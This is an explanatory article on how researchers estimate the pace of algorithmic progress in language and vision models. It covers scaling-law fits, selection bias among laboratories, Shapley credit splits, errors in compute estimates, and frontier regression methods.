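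The corrections also lowered the estimated gain from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, the estimate fell from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.6.

The factor of 22,000 comes from compounding the average rate over nine years, or a little over 14 halvings. This also compounds the uncertainty. At the slow end of the first version's interval for the preferred formula, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a total gain of about 190. At the fast end, 4.5 months gives about 17 million.

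Ho and colleagues are not surprised that no pair of models in their data shows such a gain. Showing it would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute, which a later model could match with far less, and nobody in 2014 trained one. Even with this explanation, the data contain no direct evidence of the gain. Ho and colleagues warn against concluding that modern methods could shrink today's large models to a tiny fraction of their size, and note that some innovations may help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues later based their experimental challenge on that last point.

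Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvements between actual pairs of models into shares for compute and algorithms. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. More parameters and data account for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms account for 5 to 40%. In the first version, algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

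### Is the pace constant, and the slope fixed?

The augmented scaling law assumes that efficiency grew at a constant rate from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues tested this by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year, for each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was always higher after the cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year of the first transformer. They see no strong evidence of a lasting speed-up but acknowledge that the test could easily miss a moderate one. The formula also cannot show that efficiency depends on time rather than on compute, because compute rose steadily over the same years.

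A second restriction is that the exponents are fixed, so new methods can multiply effective parameters and data but cannot make loss fall more steeply as models grow. Ho and colleagues tried a formula in which all progress comes through changing exponents, and it predicted hardly better than a formula with no progress at all. When they allowed both kinds of progress, most of it came through effective parameters and data. They concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible.

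The data support that conclusion only weakly. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, by their own account, the scaling exponents of the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers are hard to tell apart, although one is roughly six times the other. The sample could therefore easily miss a gradual change of slope. The corrected cross-validation results also no longer favour a fixed slope, though the differences are small. A formula with separate exponents for transformers now has an error of 0.044, compared with 0.047 for the preferred formula. Before the corrections, it did slightly worse (0.050 against 0.049).

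### Are all laboratories equally good?

The formula assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. This would do little harm if their differences in efficiency were random, but Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that they probably are not, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

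He sets the parameter term and the irreducible loss aside to keep the algebra short. Taking logarithms of what remains gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, is the unobserved difference between a laboratory's efficiency in using data and the average for that date. Suppose that laboratories with better methods can get by with less data because they already have the best product. Models with small datasets then do better than their data alone would explain, so extra data looks less useful than it is and the fitted β is too small. This makes the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, too high. If instead the laboratories with the most data also have the best engineers, the fitted β is too large and the estimated rate is too low. Whitfill proves these directions of bias under fairly mild conditions and finds both scenarios plausible.

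To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample and simulated the losses, setting the true rate at 0.45 a year in natural logarithms, a factor of about 1.6. Over 1,000 simulations each, the regression's average estimate was a factor of only 1.2 when the correlation between a laboratory's efficiency and the logarithm of its dataset size was 0.5, and 2.5 when it was −0.5. These results depend heavily on how much laboratories differ, which he had to guess.

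As evidence, he notes that the exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. If selection explained the whole difference, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen an 8-month halving time to six years and reduce a gain of 2.8 times a year to 1.12 times.

The two exponents aren't directly comparable, however, because the 0.37 comes from a formula with a large irreducible loss and the 0.04 from a formula with none. By the corrected Chinchilla law, 1% more data lowers the total loss of a model of Chinchilla's size by only about 0.015%. A formula without an irreducible loss would therefore need an exponent near 0.015 at that size, even if no laboratory were better than any other. Ho and colleagues refit their model with an irreducible loss and got nearly the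 same exponents, but the fitted value of that loss was about zero for WikiText-103, so the check is largely inconclusive. They attribute the low exponents to the range of compute in their sample.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Selection bias is a real threat to the estimate, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is poor evidence of its size. Ho nonetheless calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in his survey for Epoch AI.

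### Do the perplexity scores mean the same thing?

Developers did not all measure perplexity in the same way. A model predicts the next token better when it sees more of the preceding text, called its context, and contexts grew longer over the period. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this growth could have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They regard longer context as partly an algorithmic achievement. On that view, the gain belongs in the estimate, but it is then unclear how much of the total comes from more efficient learning.

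Tokenisation, the way a system splits text into pieces, also affects perplexity. Switching from whole words to fragments of words lowered the perplexity of one older network by about 30% with no other change. Adding a term for vocabulary size barely changes the estimated rate, perhaps because models tested on the same benchmark mostly use similar vocabularies. Even if every later model had made the switch and no earlier one had, the 30% drop would average about 3% a year over eleven years, or a third of the measured trend.

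Training data can have an even larger effect. When other researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, keeping the amount of data the same, its perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that is nearly four years of progress, with no new algorithm. It counts as progress if the definition includes better data, but some of it may come from Wikipedia text resembling the test. In the published version, Ho and colleagues found that about 85% of their models were trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and roughly 13% were trained on both. Using only the 85% gives a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 for the whole sample, so leaked test text does not seem to explain the result.

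### Three times a year, after 2024

Later work has supported the central figure more than the method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year using a different measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. It first estimates how much this length grows with compute within families of models that share a recipe, which reduces the problem of better laboratories choosing different budgets. It then calculates how much compute growth would explain the observed trend and subtracts the actual compute growth. The estimate includes post-training, but its first step relies on only two families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, so the close match with the 2024 figure could be luck.

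Policy work often cites the figure without its interval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes progress of about 3 times a year from Ho and colleagues, and estimates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips for AI) in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The uncertainty in that second number matters for deciding how small a cluster to monitor. The 90% interval in Ho and colleagues' published abstract gives a range from two or three chips to about 4,700.

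## Does progress save parameters, compute or data?

A better method can let a developer reach the same loss with a smaller model, less training data, or fewer operations on the same model and data. Progress is parameter-augmenting if it makes a model perform as if it had more parameters, data-augmenting if as if it had been trained on more data, and compute-augmenting if as if it had been trained with more operations.

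The augmented scaling law multiplies parameters (N) and data (D) by separate factors for algorithmic progress to get effective model size and effective data. It has no separate term for compute. But training compute is about 6ND, so a developer who needs half as many parameters or half as many tokens also needs half as much compute.

How much an efficiency multiplier helps depends on which input is scarce. Chinchilla's finite size and finite data each add about 0.08 nats to its loss, so doubling the efficiency of either would lower the loss by just under 0.02 nats. If the same model had trained on a hundredth of the text, finite data would add about 0.4 nats, and doubling data efficiency would lower the loss more than five times as much as doubling parameter efficiency.

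Text is getting scarcer relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites web text as growing by a factor of 1.03 a year and pretraining compute by a factor of 4. Parameters matter because larger models cost more to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that this cost pushes developers towards training smaller models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

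### Compute and data in image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, gave compute and data separate terms. Their measure of performance, P, is the share of ImageNet test images for which a network's first guess is right:

P = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = α₁ + α_year(Y − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

v = β₁ + β_year(Y − 2012) + β_data · ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. For AlexNet itself, every term except the two constants is therefore zero, and the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86 = 61%, close to the actual figure of about 63%. The data factor, 0.86, means that accuracy could not have exceeded 86% with AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, however much compute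 was used.

"Images" means distinct images, so training on the same images again uses more compute but no more data. α_year represents compute-augmenting progress and β_year represents data-augmenting progress. Dividing each by the coefficient on its input gives the yearly growth in effective compute and effective data, respectively.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate compute-augmenting progress at about 101% a year and data-augmenting progress at about 38%. These are rates in natural logarithms, equivalent to factors of about 2.7 and 1.5 a year. The 95% intervals for these factors are 1.3 to 8.6 for compute and 0.6 to 3.8 for data. The data interval includes 1, so the sample is compatible with no data-augmenting progress. The halving time for compute, averaged over bootstrap samples, is 8.95 months, with an interval of roughly 4 to 25 months.

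They conclude that progress was mainly compute-augmenting. The central estimates support this, but the intervals overlap so much that data efficiency could have grown as fast as compute efficiency. The sample was also too small to determine the data coefficients on its own. Without priors (starting assumptions that keep the coefficients near zero), about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic data coefficients.

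When analysts track the compute needed to reach a given score, the choice of score matters a lot, and the ceiling also helps explain why. Near the ceiling, even a slight rise in data efficiency saves a great deal of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80% and only 0.67 months at 88%. They offer AlexNet's low accuracy as one reason Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate, with a halving time of 16 months. By their own figures this explains little of the difference, because their halving time even at 60% accuracy is less than half as long.

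### A split that the language data cannot settle

The language-model fit seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. In its first version, data efficiency doubles about every nine months and parameter efficiency only about every twelve years. Part of the contrast arises because Ho and colleagues divide progress between parameters and data, not between compute and data. A language model that needs half the text also needs half the compute, so the gains they attribute to data also save compute.

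Tadepalli later pooled the two results as estimates of one quantity, using 0.92 a year for vision and 0.99 a year for language, both in natural logarithms. But the vision figure comes from the compute term alone, while the language figure is the sum of the gains in parameters and data.

A bigger problem is that the language data cannot show where the gain belongs. Without an irreducible loss, the formula makes the loss a sum of two parts:

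L = P_N + P_D

P_N is the part of the loss due to finite parameters, and P_D is the part due to finite data. A year of progress removes about α_year · P_N + β_year · P_D. In the fit, the two parts start nearly equal, at about 2.5 and 2.2 nats for the smallest model and dataset. If they were exactly equal, their total would fall each year by a fraction (α_year + β_year)/2, and only the sum of the two coefficients would matter. The total would fall 2% a year with coefficients of 0.004 and 0.036, but also with 0.020 and 0.020, or −0.020 and 0.060.

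The bootstrap samples show this trade-off, with β_year low when α_year is high. Neither differs significantly from zero, with 95% intervals of −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year. The sum of the two estimates is positive in 95.2% of 1,000 samples, so the data do support progress of some kind.

Cross-validation also cannot determine how progress splits between parameters and data, because the formulas tested have nearly the same mean squared error. The error is 0.0487 for a formula that allows progress only in data, 0.0493 for one that allows it only in parameters, and 0.0486 for the preferred formula, which allows both.

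The next table turns the coefficients from four versions of the fit into yearly factors.

| Version of the fit | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 1.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| All models from each paper, allowing for their similarity | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| With a separate term for transformers | 0.64 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Data counted again on every pass | 0.60 | 23 | 14 |

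The split in the last row is an artifact of fitting. Taken literally, it would mean that a parameter became 40% less useful every year while a token became 23 times more useful. The combined factor varies less than its parts, but it still varies, because each coefficient has to be divided by its own exponent to give a saving in compute. Moving progress from one term to the other therefore changes the total.

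### Dividing the credit for an improvement

Growth rates alone are not enough to calculate each input's share of an improvement, because in a nonlinear formula the effect of one input depends on the others. Both studies use Shapley values to divide the improvement among the inputs. As an invented example, suppose an old model has a loss of 4.0. More compute alone would reduce it to 3.2, better algorithms alone to 3.5, and both together to 3.0.

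If compute comes first, it removes 0.8 and algorithms remove the remaining 0.2. If algorithms come first, each removes 0.5. Algorithms therefore get 20% or 50% of the credit, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives compute 65% of the credit and algorithms 35%. Three inputs have six possible orders to average, and four have 24.

In vision, algorithms account for 25 to 71% of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks. The share is highest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, which were both trained on the same number of images, and lowest between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, where more compute accounts for half the improvement and more data for a quarter. Compute-augmenting progress accounts for 4 to 11 times as much improvement as data-augmenting progress, though these ratios depend on the same loosely estimated coefficients.

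In language, the method attributes 60 to 95% of the gains to scaling, and it also breaks down the shares for scaling and algorithmic progress. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, for example, it attributes 49% of the gain to more parameters, 32% to more data, 17% to data efficiency and 2% to parameter efficiency. The split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is no more reliable than the coefficients used to calculate it.

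These shares do not measure the rate of algorithmic progress, because the share credited to algorithms can fall while they improve at a constant pace if compute budgets start to grow faster. Ho and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the algorithmic share falls in later pairs of language models, since their fit shows no slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer. For the same reason, the higher percentages in vision are not evidence that vision researchers made faster progress.

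### Better learning or better data

Even a reliable split would leave "data efficiency" ambiguous. If a team removes spam and duplicates from its training text, the model learns more from each remaining token, so effective data rises even though the learning algorithm has not changed. Ho and colleagues count tokens without regard to quality, and acknowledge that their formula cannot separate better data from better algorithms. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment that crosses recipes with datasets, attributes more of the gain to the datasets than to the recipes. This is less of a problem for the vision study, because many of its networks were trained on the same ImageNet pictures.

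Some recent experiments hold the dataset fixed to isolate the effect of better learning. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes the usual measure. Researchers fit a law for how the loss of a reference recipe falls with more data, then use it to estimate how much data that recipe would need to match each method's loss. This amount is the method's "effective data", and the ratio between two methods' effective data is the gain in data efficiency.

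Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. This figure is for the limit of infinitely many models of infinite size, which they extrapolated from smaller runs. Much of the benefit is still achievable in practice, since a single 300-million-parameter model that learned from eight others kept 83% of the gain from combining them.

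In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Their method saves many versions of a model during training, uses each as a teacher for the next, and gives more weight to the versions that predict best together. Combining eight ordinary models already matched what the benchmark's reference recipe would achieve with about 10 times the data. The new method raised that multiplier to about 12 with the same 256 passes over the data, and to 12.9 with 960. The whole increase from 10 to 12.9 corresponds to a fall of 0.06 nats in loss. On three question-answering tests, the multiplier for the largest run ranges from 13 to 20, so it depends heavily on the measure.

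The two studies use different datasets and reference recipes, and only the first takes compute to infinity, so the increase from 5.17 in 2025 to 12.9 in 2026 does not establish growth of 2.5 times a year. The studies show that large gains from better learning are possible, but they don't measure how fast the field has been making them.

These gains also require a lot of compute. Training a model of that size for 960 passes takes about 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, 960 times as much as a single pass. The method is attractive to a developer who has run out of text, but one with plenty of text could do better by using the compute to train on fresh tokens.

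It is uncertain whether such savings would carry over to large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied repeating a dataset, the simplest way to stretch it. They replaced D in the scaling law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. They fitted η on models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that the benefit of repetition levels off, sooner for larger models.

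For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, their constants imply that repeating the data endlessly helps at most as much as adding about four extra datasets of fresh text. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the limit falls to about 1.5 datasets. Kim and colleagues, whose method combines models as well as repeating data, predict that their savings will persist with larger datasets, but this is also an extrapolation from small runs.

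## Separating the passage of time from the growth of compute

Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress by working out how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of an economy's growth that economists attribute to productivity because extra labour and capital don't explain it. The remainder is only accurate if the effect of compute is measured accurately, which is hard because compute grew as methods improved. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study.

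METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the length of the tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted the same task lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and found that ten times more compute goes with tasks about five times longer. But the plot doesn't account for release dates, so the fivefold increase includes any gains from later methods. If efficiency had grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year while compute grew by 0.6, ten times more compute alone would have made tasks only about 2.4 times longer.

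### The total is easier to measure than its parts

A simple version of the regression shows where the difficulty lies. Let performance, P, depend on the base-10 logarithm of compute, c, plus efficiency, which grows by g OOMs a year:

P = a + b(c + gt)

Here t is the date in years and b is the gain in performance from one OOM of compute. The regression estimates a slope for compute, b, and a slope for time, bg. Dividing the time slope by the compute slope gives g.

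Now suppose that every model's compute lay exactly on a trend that rises by γ OOMs a year. Performance would then rise by b(γ + g) a year, and the data would reveal only this total, S. A large b with a small g would fit exactly as well as a small b with a large g. Real models scatter around the trend, and the regression uses that scatter to estimate b. Its answer for g is then:

ĝ = S/b̂ − γ

The hats mark estimates. An error in b̂ carries over directly to ĝ. The table uses invented but realistic values, with a true g of 0.5 and a γ of 0.6. That γ means compute doubles every six months, the historical pace that Ho and colleagues cite.

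| Error in the compute slope | Estimated OOMs per year | Estimated factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% too low | 1.23 | 17 |
| 20% too low | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| None | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 20% too high | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 40% too high | 0.19 | 1.5 |

Underestimating the slope distorts the estimate more than overestimating it does, which may be one reason published intervals tend to extend further toward faster rates of progress than toward slower ones.

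For a given sample size, noise level and overall spread of compute, a correlation of r between date and log compute multiplies the standard error of b̂ by 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is only 1.2 when r is 0.5, but 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. Making up for a correlation of 0.9 would take about five times as many models, and for 0.99 about fifty times as many.

Samples in this field are too small to estimate progress reliably from a subset of models. When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, which were nearly half of their models, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the figure for the full sample. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed to reach a given loss was rising, so the data from the remaining models did not rule out a lack of progress.

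### Models that break the trend

Models close to the compute trend add little information about b. The useful models are those that used unusually little or unusually much compute for their date, such as a small model from last year or a very large one from ten years ago.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, are useful to compare because they used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to convert this improvement into compute, and gets a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. The conversion requires a value for b, and the GPT models used to estimate it came out over several years. Their slope therefore probably includes some algorithmic progress, which would make the rate too low. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b works through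 a problem before answering, so some of its advantage comes from the compute it uses to answer.

Large old models are much rarer. For example, public data do not show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the methods of its time.

Anyone with a modest budget can train small models today, but Epoch AI's researchers warned, in a discussion of their vision study, that this would not fully separate the effects of time and compute. Techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, and few people work much on methods for small budgets. Small models therefore perform worse than they could, which makes the estimate of b too high and hides some of the algorithmic progress.

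A slowdown in compute growth would also help. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, and Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If γ were zero and the true factor were 3.2, a 20% error in b̂ would give an estimate between 2.6 and 4.2, compared with 2.1 to 6.0 in the table. However, compute is hardest to find out for recent models.

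### Better laboratories may choose different budgets

A larger sample reduces random error in b̂, but it doesn't help if laboratories with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less. To see the effect, let efficiency be gt + u, where u is how far a laboratory is above or below the average for that date. Suppose that u rises by λ for each OOM of compute above the trend:

u = λ(c − c₀ − γt)

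c₀ is the trend's starting value. Any other variation in u that is unrelated to compute and date only adds noise. Putting this into the formula for performance and collecting terms gives:

P = constant + b(1 + λ)c + b(g − λγ)t

The regression cannot see u, so it reports b(1 + λ) as the slope for compute and b(g − λγ) as the slope for time. Their ratio is:

ĝ = (g − λγ)/(1 + λ)

With g = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 again, a λ of 0.2 gives an estimated rate of 0.38/1.2 = 0.32 OOMs a year, or a factor of about 2.1. A λ of −0.2 gives 0.62/0.8 = 0.78 OOMs, or a factor of about 6. The true factor is 3.2 in both cases. Nobody has measured λ, so these values are only illustrative, but they don't require large differences between laboratories. With a λ of 0.2, a laboratory with ten times the usual compute is 1.6 times as efficient as its contemporaries.

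λ could plausibly be positive or negative. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics of Scher's post for MIRI considered inefficient, would make it negative. One critic suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic may be an example of the reverse, a company that needs less compute because its methods are good, which also makes λ negative. In the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. In a sample that also includes university groups with small budgets, λ could easily be positive, because the big companies have both more compute and more engineers. A study of language models since 2012 may therefore be biased in the opposite direction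 from a study of recent leading models.

### Could true progress be nine times slower?

The same algebra underlies Whitfill's critique of Ho and colleagues, with training data in place of compute. In the notation used here, his general result for the bias is:

ĝ − g = −λ(g + γ)/(1 + λ)

λ is now the covariance between a laboratory's efficiency and the logarithm of its dataset size, divided by the variance of the latter around its trend. The result holds as long as λ is above −1. Below that, the regression would conclude that more data makes models worse. The bias also grows with γ, so rapid growth in datasets makes any given λ more harmful. Working backwards from his simulations, which turned a true factor of 1.6 into 1.2 or 2.5, λ was about 0.25 in one direction or the other, and datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year.

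Whitfill's ninefold figure depends on selection explaining the whole gap between the exponents of 0.37 and 0.04. This requires 1 + λ to equal 0.04/0.37, so λ would be about −0.89. Averaged over the whole field, a developer with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would then have to be almost eight times worse at using it, which is hard to believe.

The ninefold correction also changes only the exponent on data and leaves the coefficient on time as it was. By Whitfill's own proof, selection distorts both. Correcting both means solving the formula for the true rate:

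g = (1 + λ)ĝ + λγ

Ho and colleagues' coefficients give ĝ = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 a year in natural logarithms, and growth of 2.6-fold a year makes γ about 0.95. With λ = −0.89, the true rate is about −0.75, which would mean that data efficiency fell by more than half every year. Selection therefore cannot fully explain the gap between the exponents, at least in Whitfill's simplified model.

A much smaller bias would still matter. If estimated progress is 2.8 times a year and compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, a λ of −0.2 would lower the true rate to 1.7 times a year, and a λ of 0.2 would raise it to 4.5. At −0.43, there would have been no progress at all. A laboratory with ten times the usual compute would then have to be 2.7 times less efficient than the others. That seems extreme for a whole sample, but it fits some critics' view of particular models fairly well.

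Despite the critique, Ho still thinks the rate of progress is "several times per year". In the survey for Epoch AI, he argues that different approaches all point to rapid progress and that this is probably not a coincidence. He adds that the results are consistent with those for computer vision and with remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The agreement between approaches is weaker support than it looks, because most of the approaches are observational and Whitfill says his argument applies to almost all observational estimates. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is better evidence against his objection, because OpenAI trained both models with about the same compute, but it is only one pair.

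### Errors in the compute figures

Most compute figures are outsiders' estimates, so they would contain errors even if laboratories were equally good. Random errors in these figures spread the points sideways on a plot of performance against compute, which flattens the fitted slope. Because the date is known almost exactly and compute has grown over time, the regression attributes some of compute's effect to time.

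The estimated slope shrinks to this fraction of its true value:

σ_v²/(σ_v² + σ_w²)

σ_v is the typical distance of true compute from its trend, and σ_w is the typical error in the recorded figure, both in OOMs. With the same invented rates as before, suppose that models typically lie one OOM from the trend and that the recorded figures are typically wrong by a factor of two. The estimate then rises from 3.2 to 4.0 times a year. If models lie only half an OOM from the trend, as they might in a sample limited to leading models, the same errors raise the estimate to about 8. A wide range of compute over the whole period offers no protection, because only the spread around the trend counts.

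Systematic errors can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Overestimating every figure by the same factor would not change the estimated rate, but if the overestimate grows by δ OOMs a year, the regression returns g − δ. For example, if public figures were accurate two years ago and are four times too high now, δ is 0.3, and true progress of 3.2 times a year would be estimated as 1.6 times a year.

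This possibility became more serious in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. He said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP and that the figure includes post-training.

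In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov explained why his estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining the Opus 4 models was probably too high. He had assumed that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips and 8-bit arithmetic. After the announcement, he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used about 25,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed on these chips. Together, the two changes reduce his estimate about fourfold.

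An error of that size in recent models could hide a good deal of progress. It is unclear how much it distorts existing estimates, because Kaplan's statement provides an upper limit for most models, not a figure for each. If the overestimates vary a lot between models, they also act as random error and push the estimated rate up.

Other training compute goes uncounted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers have since relied more on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, which compute-based rules often leave out. If an analyst counts only pretraining, and its share of total training compute falls from 95% to 50% over two years, the omission multiplies the estimated yearly factor by about 1.4. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much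 this offsets the overestimates.

### Getting a better estimate of the compute slope

One standard way to handle differences between laboratories is to add a fixed effect, a separate constant for each laboratory, so that the regression compares a developer's models only with one another. This removes any advantage that stays the same over the years, but it does not correct for a laboratory that improves faster than the rest or saves its best methods for its largest runs. It also discards the comparisons between large and small developers, and compute and date may be even more closely correlated within a single company. If the correlation rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the multiplier on the standard error would nearly double, from 1.7 to 3.2. Few developers have enough models with known compute to keep the estimate precise despite that increase.

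Comparing models within a family that shares a recipe is more promising. The date and the methods hardly vary, so differences in performance give b directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets its main estimate of about 6 times a year this way. According to Ho's survey for Epoch AI, an ordinary least-squares regression in the same study gives 20 times a year, with an interval from 7 to 40. Random errors in the compute figures or a negative λ would make the regression estimate the higher of the two.

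The slope still depends on the family, and the 95% intervals for the rate of progress estimated from different families together range from 2 to 50 times a year. Developers often train their smallest models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Those models then score poorly for the compute they used, which makes the slope too steep and the estimate of progress too low. If the small models were trained on the outputs of the largest one, the slope is too shallow and the estimate too high.

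Experiments can avoid these problems because the researcher decides how much compute each run gets. Whitfill recommends assigning compute or algorithms at random. With the invented rates used above, an experiment that measured b to within 5% would narrow the estimate to between 2.8 and 3.6 times a year, if S and γ were accurate. But the slope has to come from the same measure of performance as the rest of the analysis, so an experimental slope for loss on web text cannot simply replace the slope for exam scores. It also has to come from a similar scale, since some innovations help only large models.

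Where experiments are too expensive, Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting the quality of its algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips might qualify. Export controls probably would not, because a laboratory that expects to be short of chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency. In November 2025, Whitfill and Ho, the lead author of the study Whitfill had criticised, argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments were now the best way to get better evidence.

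The companies could settle some of this. Davidson thinks they probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the data. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that disclosure would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Exact figures would remove the errors in recorded compute, but λ would remain a problem unless companies also revealed how their methods compare at equal compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal systems and data, which might let the evaluators make such comparisons without publishing the methods themselves.

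## Record-setting models or the whole sample

Laboratories differ in how well they use compute, so a yearly rate of progress can describe either the best methods anyone has or the methods of a typical developer. Forecasting what the leading company will build next requires the first rate, while estimating how many developers could soon build a given system requires the second. The two rates can differ because secrecy helps the leaders pull ahead and open publication helps the rest catch up.

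On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, the average score has risen faster than the record, but much of that faster rise comes from a change in the kind of model in the data. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the average rose 39 points, from 103 for the 50 models from 2023 to 142 for the 60 models from 2025. The record rose only 29 points between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 126 to 155. About half of the 2023 models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and hardly any of the 2025 models are that small.

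### Four ways to fit the line

Suppose an analyst has calculated each model's efficiency, e, as the base-10 logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older recipe. Each method below fits a line to e against release date, and the slope is the rate of progress in OOMs a year.

Ordinary regression uses every model and minimises the sum of squared errors, so the line follows average practice. This method assumes that the sample represents the field equally well in every year.

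Regression on running records, the method of Hernandez and Brown, uses only the models that beat all earlier ones. It relies on the figures for those few models being accurate.

Quantile regression uses the whole sample but aims for a chosen rank instead of the average. For the 90th percentile, it looks for the line that minimises

0.9 × (total distance of the models above the line) + 0.1 × (total distance of the models below it)

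A 90th-percentile regression penalizes errors for models above the line nine times as heavily as errors for models below it, so about 10% of the models end up above the line. A single outlier barely moves it. But in a sample of 50, only about five models lie above the line, which makes its slope imprecise, and adding many weak models to the sample lowers the 90th percentile.

Stochastic frontier analysis, which economists developed in the 1970s to study how efficiently firms produce, tries to tell a bad recipe from a bad measurement:

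e = a + gt + v − w

The frontier, a + gt, is the efficiency of best practice at date t. Measurement noise, v, can be positive or negative, while a model's shortfall from best practice, w, is never negative. The data show only the combined deviation, v − w, so the method separates the two by the shape of the scatter. Noise alone would scatter the models evenly on both sides of the line, but shortfalls stretch the scatter downwards. The analyst has to assume a distribution for w, usually half of a bell curve. If the scatter happens to stretch upwards, as it might when a few compute figures are much too low, the standard version of the method estimates zero inefficiency and returns the ordinary regression line.

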